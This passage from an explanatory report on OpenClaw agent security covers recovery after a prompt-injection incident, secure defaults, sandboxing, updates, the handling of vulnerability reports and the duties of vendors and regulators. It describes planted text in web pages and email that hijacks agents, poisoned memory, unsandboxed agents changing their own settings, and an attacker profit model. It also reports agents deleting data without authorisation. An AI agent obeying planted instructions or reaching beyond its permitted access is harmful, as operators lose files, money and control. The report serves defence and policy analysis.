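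5. **Inspect scheduled tasks, skills and memory.** She looks at OpenClaw's jobs and the server's own, then at recently changed skills, memory files, paired devices and settings. The aim is to find the earliest sign of the attack and any other account it reached. Deleting suspicious entries one by one can't show that none remain.

6. **Rebuild from a known state.** She installs a fresh operating system and the current version of OpenClaw, then enters the settings again by hand. Eykholt and colleagues explain why cleaning the old system is risky: an unsandboxed OpenClaw agent can change its own code and settings, and on a server that grants administrator rights without a password, an attacker could gain lasting control of the whole machine. They derived this from the software's design in February 2026 and report no such attack.

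A full backup is safe only if it predates the first hostile text, which may have arrived weeks before the first visible damage. If she can't determine that date, she can retype the few facts the agent needs, such as her accountant's address, instead of restoring the old memory files.

Before reconnecting real accounts, the freelancer should run the deep audit, confirm that the old tokens no longer work and repeat the marker test with the kind of message that caused the incident. OpenClaw recommends restoring only as much access as the agent needs for its work. She should therefore start with read-only mail, check the logs for a few days and then let the agent write drafts.

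## What maintainers, model providers and regulators can change for all users

The freelancer needs several days to map, restrict and test her agent, and many operators will never do this work. The people who write the software, train the model or run the mail service can protect those operators anyway.

### Why defaults matter more than advice

Under the profit model's assumptions, planting text on web pages breaks even with one million unprotected agents. The table compares persuading operators to harden their agents with changing a default setting, for three million people who each run an agent. That number comes from an unverified claim about OpenClaw, and the shares in the table are also assumptions.

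| Protection | Agents protected | Agents still exposed | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,000,000 | $10,000 |
| 10% of operators harden by hand | 300,000 | 2,700,000 | $8,500 |
| A default protects 70% | 2,100,000 | 900,000 | −$500 |

The 900,000 operators whom the default doesn't cover benefit too, because the campaign no longer pays.

This calculation assumes that the protection blocks the attack completely. If it stopped only 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the attacker would make $550. At 70% coverage, the protection has to stop more than 95% of those attacks for the campaign to lose money.

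Bulk email attacks are harder to make unprofitable. They pay when more than one recipient in 50,000 has an unprotected agent, which is 100,000 of an assumed five billion email users. To bring the number of unprotected agents down to 100,000, a default setting would have to protect almost 97% of agents if there are three million, or 80% if there are only half a million.

Nobody seems to have measured how many OpenClaw operators harden their agents by hand and how many keep the defaults. But even among IT service providers surveyed by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

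Defaults can also fail to protect users if they get in the way of ordinary work, because people may switch them off. OpenClaw's May 2026 security roadmap describes users who turn on "YOLO mode" after a few minutes of permission prompts so they can continue working.

### OpenClaw's record since January

OpenClaw has improved its handling of security flaws more than its defaults.

| Area | Early 2026 | By November 2026 |
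|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Gateway login off until late January; sandbox off | Login on; sandbox apparently still off |
| Releases and updates | Steinberger released versions alone | A second employee takes part; automatic updates are optional |
| Security flaws | Each report interrupted other work | Written rules for judging reports, automated checks and an outside audit |
| Staff | Mostly volunteers | Ten full-time foundation staff, volunteers and people paid by other companies |
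| Documentation | Security pages that many users would struggle to understand | More detailed guides and a page that collects security updates |

Brandon Vigliarolo reviewed OpenClaw 2.0 for The Register on August 31, the day after its release. He objected that the sandbox doesn't start automatically and that OpenClaw stores passwords and access keys unencrypted. He also found no network or file-system boundaries between people who share a session. He concluded that the release made OpenClaw easier to install but didn't make it secure by default.

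OpenClaw's post about the release focuses on easier setup and the new browser app. It lists security among the areas the update touched but doesn't discuss the sandbox or encryption. TechSpot also reports that the sandbox stayed off, but credits version 2.0 with several improvements. For example, operators can enter a password through a masked prompt that keeps it out of the conversation, and a one-time approval expires if the automation's behaviour changes.

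Vigliarolo's objection about the sandbox is probably more important than the one about encryption. An always-on agent has to use its passwords without anyone there to unlock them, so an infostealer running under the same account could probably get them even if they were encrypted. Encryption would help more if someone obtained a backup or an old disk.

There is no sign that either default has changed since. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), a machine-written summary of one user's test of the September version, reports that the built-in audit flagged the sandbox as disabled and that the agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder. OpenClaw's summary of the October release mentions skill discovery and full backups, but neither a new sandbox default nor encrypted secrets.

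The default also matters in a dispute over *Agents of Chaos*. In OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger complains that the researchers disabled guardrails, gave the agents administrator rights and broad command access, used no sandbox, and then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". His complaint about the disabled guardrails is fair, but OpenClaw does give users broad command access without a sandbox by default.

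OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a sandbox by default. *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that commands can change files only in the project folder and have no network connection. Commands can still read most other files on the computer, including any that contain access keys, because many programming tools need files outside the project. A hijacked agent could also alter a program in the project folder that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox.

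The same default would cause OpenClaw's operators more trouble. Chat would keep working, because the gateway runs outside the sandbox, but an agent that reads mail with a command-line program, as Summer Yue's apparently did, would lose access to the mailbox. A less disruptive default would sandbox only new installations and let the operator approve during setup the connections the agent needs.

### Automatic updates

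Automatic updates are off by default in OpenClaw, according to its September 2026 documentation. An operator can switch them on in the settings, but they work only if the gateway runs as a managed background service. When an update is due, the gateway waits for current work to finish and gives a minute's warning, or starts the update after 15 minutes if the work is still going. An administrator can postpone the update once, for an hour.

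Operators on the "extended-stable" channel, which the project introduced for critical workloads, get only a notice of each update and must install it themselves. They have fewer changes to worry about but have to watch for security fixes.

CVE-2026-25253, one of the flaws the project fixed in late January, shows the risk of the current default. The details became public on February 3, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, and operators who had updated immediately were already protected. But most of the exposed installations that SecurityScorecard found lacked the fix. Updating late has since become more dangerous. In November, Help Net Security reported Google's finding that at least one attack operation no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack.

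Still, maintainers have good reasons not to force every release on everyone. OpenClaw's blog describes a "rough week" around two releases in late April, and a later post discusses why updates were hard to get right. An attacker who compromised the release process could also use automatic updates to reach thousands of machines. Help Net Security reports that someone slipped password-stealing software into two releases of Microsoft's official agent framework. Steinberger used to release OpenClaw alone. Now another foundation employee takes part, and each release has to pass automated checks and receive a sign-off, which should make such an attack harder.

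Automatic security fixes seem the better default for people who run OpenClaw at home. The project could release them separately from new features and in stages, so that a bad release would reach only some installations before someone noticed.

### Handling 1,309 security reports

GitHub showed 1,309 security advisories for OpenClaw between January 10 and April 30, or about 12 a day. Steinberger reports that the project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw, it published 14 and rejected 95.

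The high rejection rate shows how much time the maintainers lose to poor reports, but the reports rejected as "invalid" can include harmful attacks, such as those in which planted text steers the model and could cause the freelancer to lose her files. Steinberger also reports that far fewer advisories now arrive. The code may have improved, but researchers may also have learned which reports the project will reject.

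OpenClaw's maintainers have tried to avoid repeating old mistakes. By May they had written 148 rules that check code changes for patterns found in earlier flaws. They chose precise rules because people learn to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms.

Outsiders can also look for flaws, because the code is public. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* reports that his company's AI system found 15 flaws, one critical and nine of high severity, and that all of them are patched. According to AISLE, these were 21% of the 73 flaws disclosed at the time. The company sells this kind of analysis, but anyone can check the published advisories.

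OpenClaw has also completed an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, arranged through OpenAI. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which AI models look for flaws and security engineers review the findings before they reach maintainers. In its first week, the programme produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Reviewed findings help volunteers more than unchecked reports would, though a completed audit can't show how many flaws remain.

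Much of the other help comes from companies with an interest in OpenClaw. Tencent pays for full-time maintainers who work on security and ClawHub, and NVIDIA has contributed engineering time. Most of the project's other maintainers have day jobs. OpenClaw's security programme describes their work as "best effort", so operators have no guarantee that anyone will fix a flaw by a given date.

Better documentation has limits too. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher Fortune interviewed in February, acknowledged the project's security pages but doubted that most average users would fully understand the problems. SecurityWeek reports that Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI gave up on repeated warnings and wrote SecureClaw, a free tool that audits an installation. But the tool protects only people who know about it and install it, so it has much the same weakness as the warnings.

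### What an open-source project can't enforce

OpenClaw can choose the default settings for new installations and refuse to distribute a skill through ClawHub. It can't stop the freelancer from turning off the sandbox on her own server or installing a skill that someone sent her. OpenClaw accepts this, writing that the project "should not pretend users do not own their own machines".

Anyone can also copy the code and publish a changed version, called a fork. A fork's users depend on its developers to include OpenClaw's security fixes. Each published fix reveals the flaw to attackers, who then have a month to exploit it in a fork that is a month behind.

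The project can still make the safe choice easier, for example by attaching safety evidence to a particular version of a plug-in on ClawHub. But the registry's scanner also wrongly marks honest authors' work as suspicious. In one month the team closed more than 700 moderation issues, and about 460 of them were appeals over such mistakes.

Steinberger argues that openness is why OpenClaw became safer quickly. The flaws outsiders have found support his argument, as does the fix for ClawJacked, which took less than a day. But openness also lets attackers study the code and practice attacks on their own copies. A fast fix doesn't help operators who never install it, so the benefit of openness depends heavily on how well updates reach users.

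### What model, mail and payment companies can do

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, divides responsibility among five groups in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*.

| Group | Main responsibility | In the freelancer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Making models resist planted instructions and poisoned memory | The company that trained her model |
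| Deployers | Sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and logs | Mostly the freelancer |
| Tool and harness makers | The tools and software around the model | OpenClaw and the authors of her skills |
| Third parties | Detecting what an agent has authority to do, where possible | Shops and other services that her agent uses |
| Users | Choosing what the agent may do, and revoking permissions | The freelancer |

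An OpenClaw operator has to do most of the deployer's work as well as the user's, and she bears most of the losses. TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, written by someone who works for a services company, notes that whoever granted the assistant access remains accountable. Maintainers and model companies therefore have less to lose from a weak default than the people who use it.

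A model company can protect every agent that uses its model without changing the agents' settings. If better training halved the success rate of planted text across all models, the web campaign would need two million agents to break even instead of one million. But more training on attacks doesn't always work. In an academic study reported by Help Net Security, agents retrained on a larger collection of injections became easier to hijack in three of four tests. A company also can't improve a copy of an old model stored on an operator's own computer.

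Some protections belong in the software around the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes systems that stop an agent from automatically opening a web address unless it is already publicly indexed. An attacker could then no longer obtain a contract by getting the agent to open a newly invented address that contains the contract's text. OpenClaw could make this the default, though it would also block some private links that clients send.

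Mail services can set limits that apply to any agent, even a fork with every protection switched off. They could offer separate permissions for saving a draft and sending it, or let the freelancer restrict outgoing mail to approved recipients. The forum also suggests permissions that last only as long as a task. These would suit an agent that searches old mail once a month but would be awkward for one that checks the inbox every hour.

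Spam filters can complement a safer default. If they stopped nine out of ten hostile messages, an attacker sending bulk email would need about one million exposed agents to break even instead of 100,000, so the 900,000 left exposed in the first example would be too few.

Payment companies can reduce what a thief keeps. For example, a card issuer could offer a separate card for the agent and ask the freelancer to confirm the first payment to any new shop. If issuers stopped 95% of thefts instead of the assumed 90%, the attacker's average income per success would fall from $500 to $250, and the web campaign would again need two million agents.

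It would help if services could distinguish an agent from its user. The forum points out that common login systems assume one identified user and software that behaves predictably. So a shop may see only a valid login and a saved card, and not know that the freelancer's agent placed the order. New standards could let the shop check what the agent may buy, but the forum still lists this as an open problem. It gives no figures for how much any of its recommended measures reduces attacks.

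### Warnings and restrictions by governments

In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to restrict OpenClaw use by state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing unauthorised deletion of data, leaks and excessive energy use. At the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around the software.

These policies are less contradictory than they look, because the restrictions apply where a hijacked agent could do the most damage. In the profit model, the restrictions mainly reduce the value of the average victim. They don't make a private user's installation safer. They evidently didn't end public interest either, since students and retirees were still lining up for agents in April.

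Dutch authorities have warned that open-source agents could become "Trojan horses" for attackers, according to *OpenClaw Secure Builds*, a machine-written digest. The digest mentions a need for stronger security but gives operators no specific advice.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers instead. They have had to report exploited flaws since September 2026, and Aurimas Bakas of Copla told Help Net Security that they need a register of every product version still in use. These duties could matter for companies that sell products based on OpenClaw, such as Microsoft with its Autopilot. The law's requirements for a non-profit that gives its code away are less clear, and OpenClaw can't keep a complete register because anyone can install it without an account.

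No public evidence shows that any of these measures has reduced attacks or made installations safer. Nobody has published comparable counts from before and after China's restrictions, and the European reporting duties are too recent to judge. The foundation could provide some evidence from OpenClaw's daily update check and optional anonymous usage statistics, which might show how many installations are up to date or use the sandbox. Operators can switch both off, so the figures would be incomplete, but publishing them monthly could still show whether a new default or a government warning had changed what people do.
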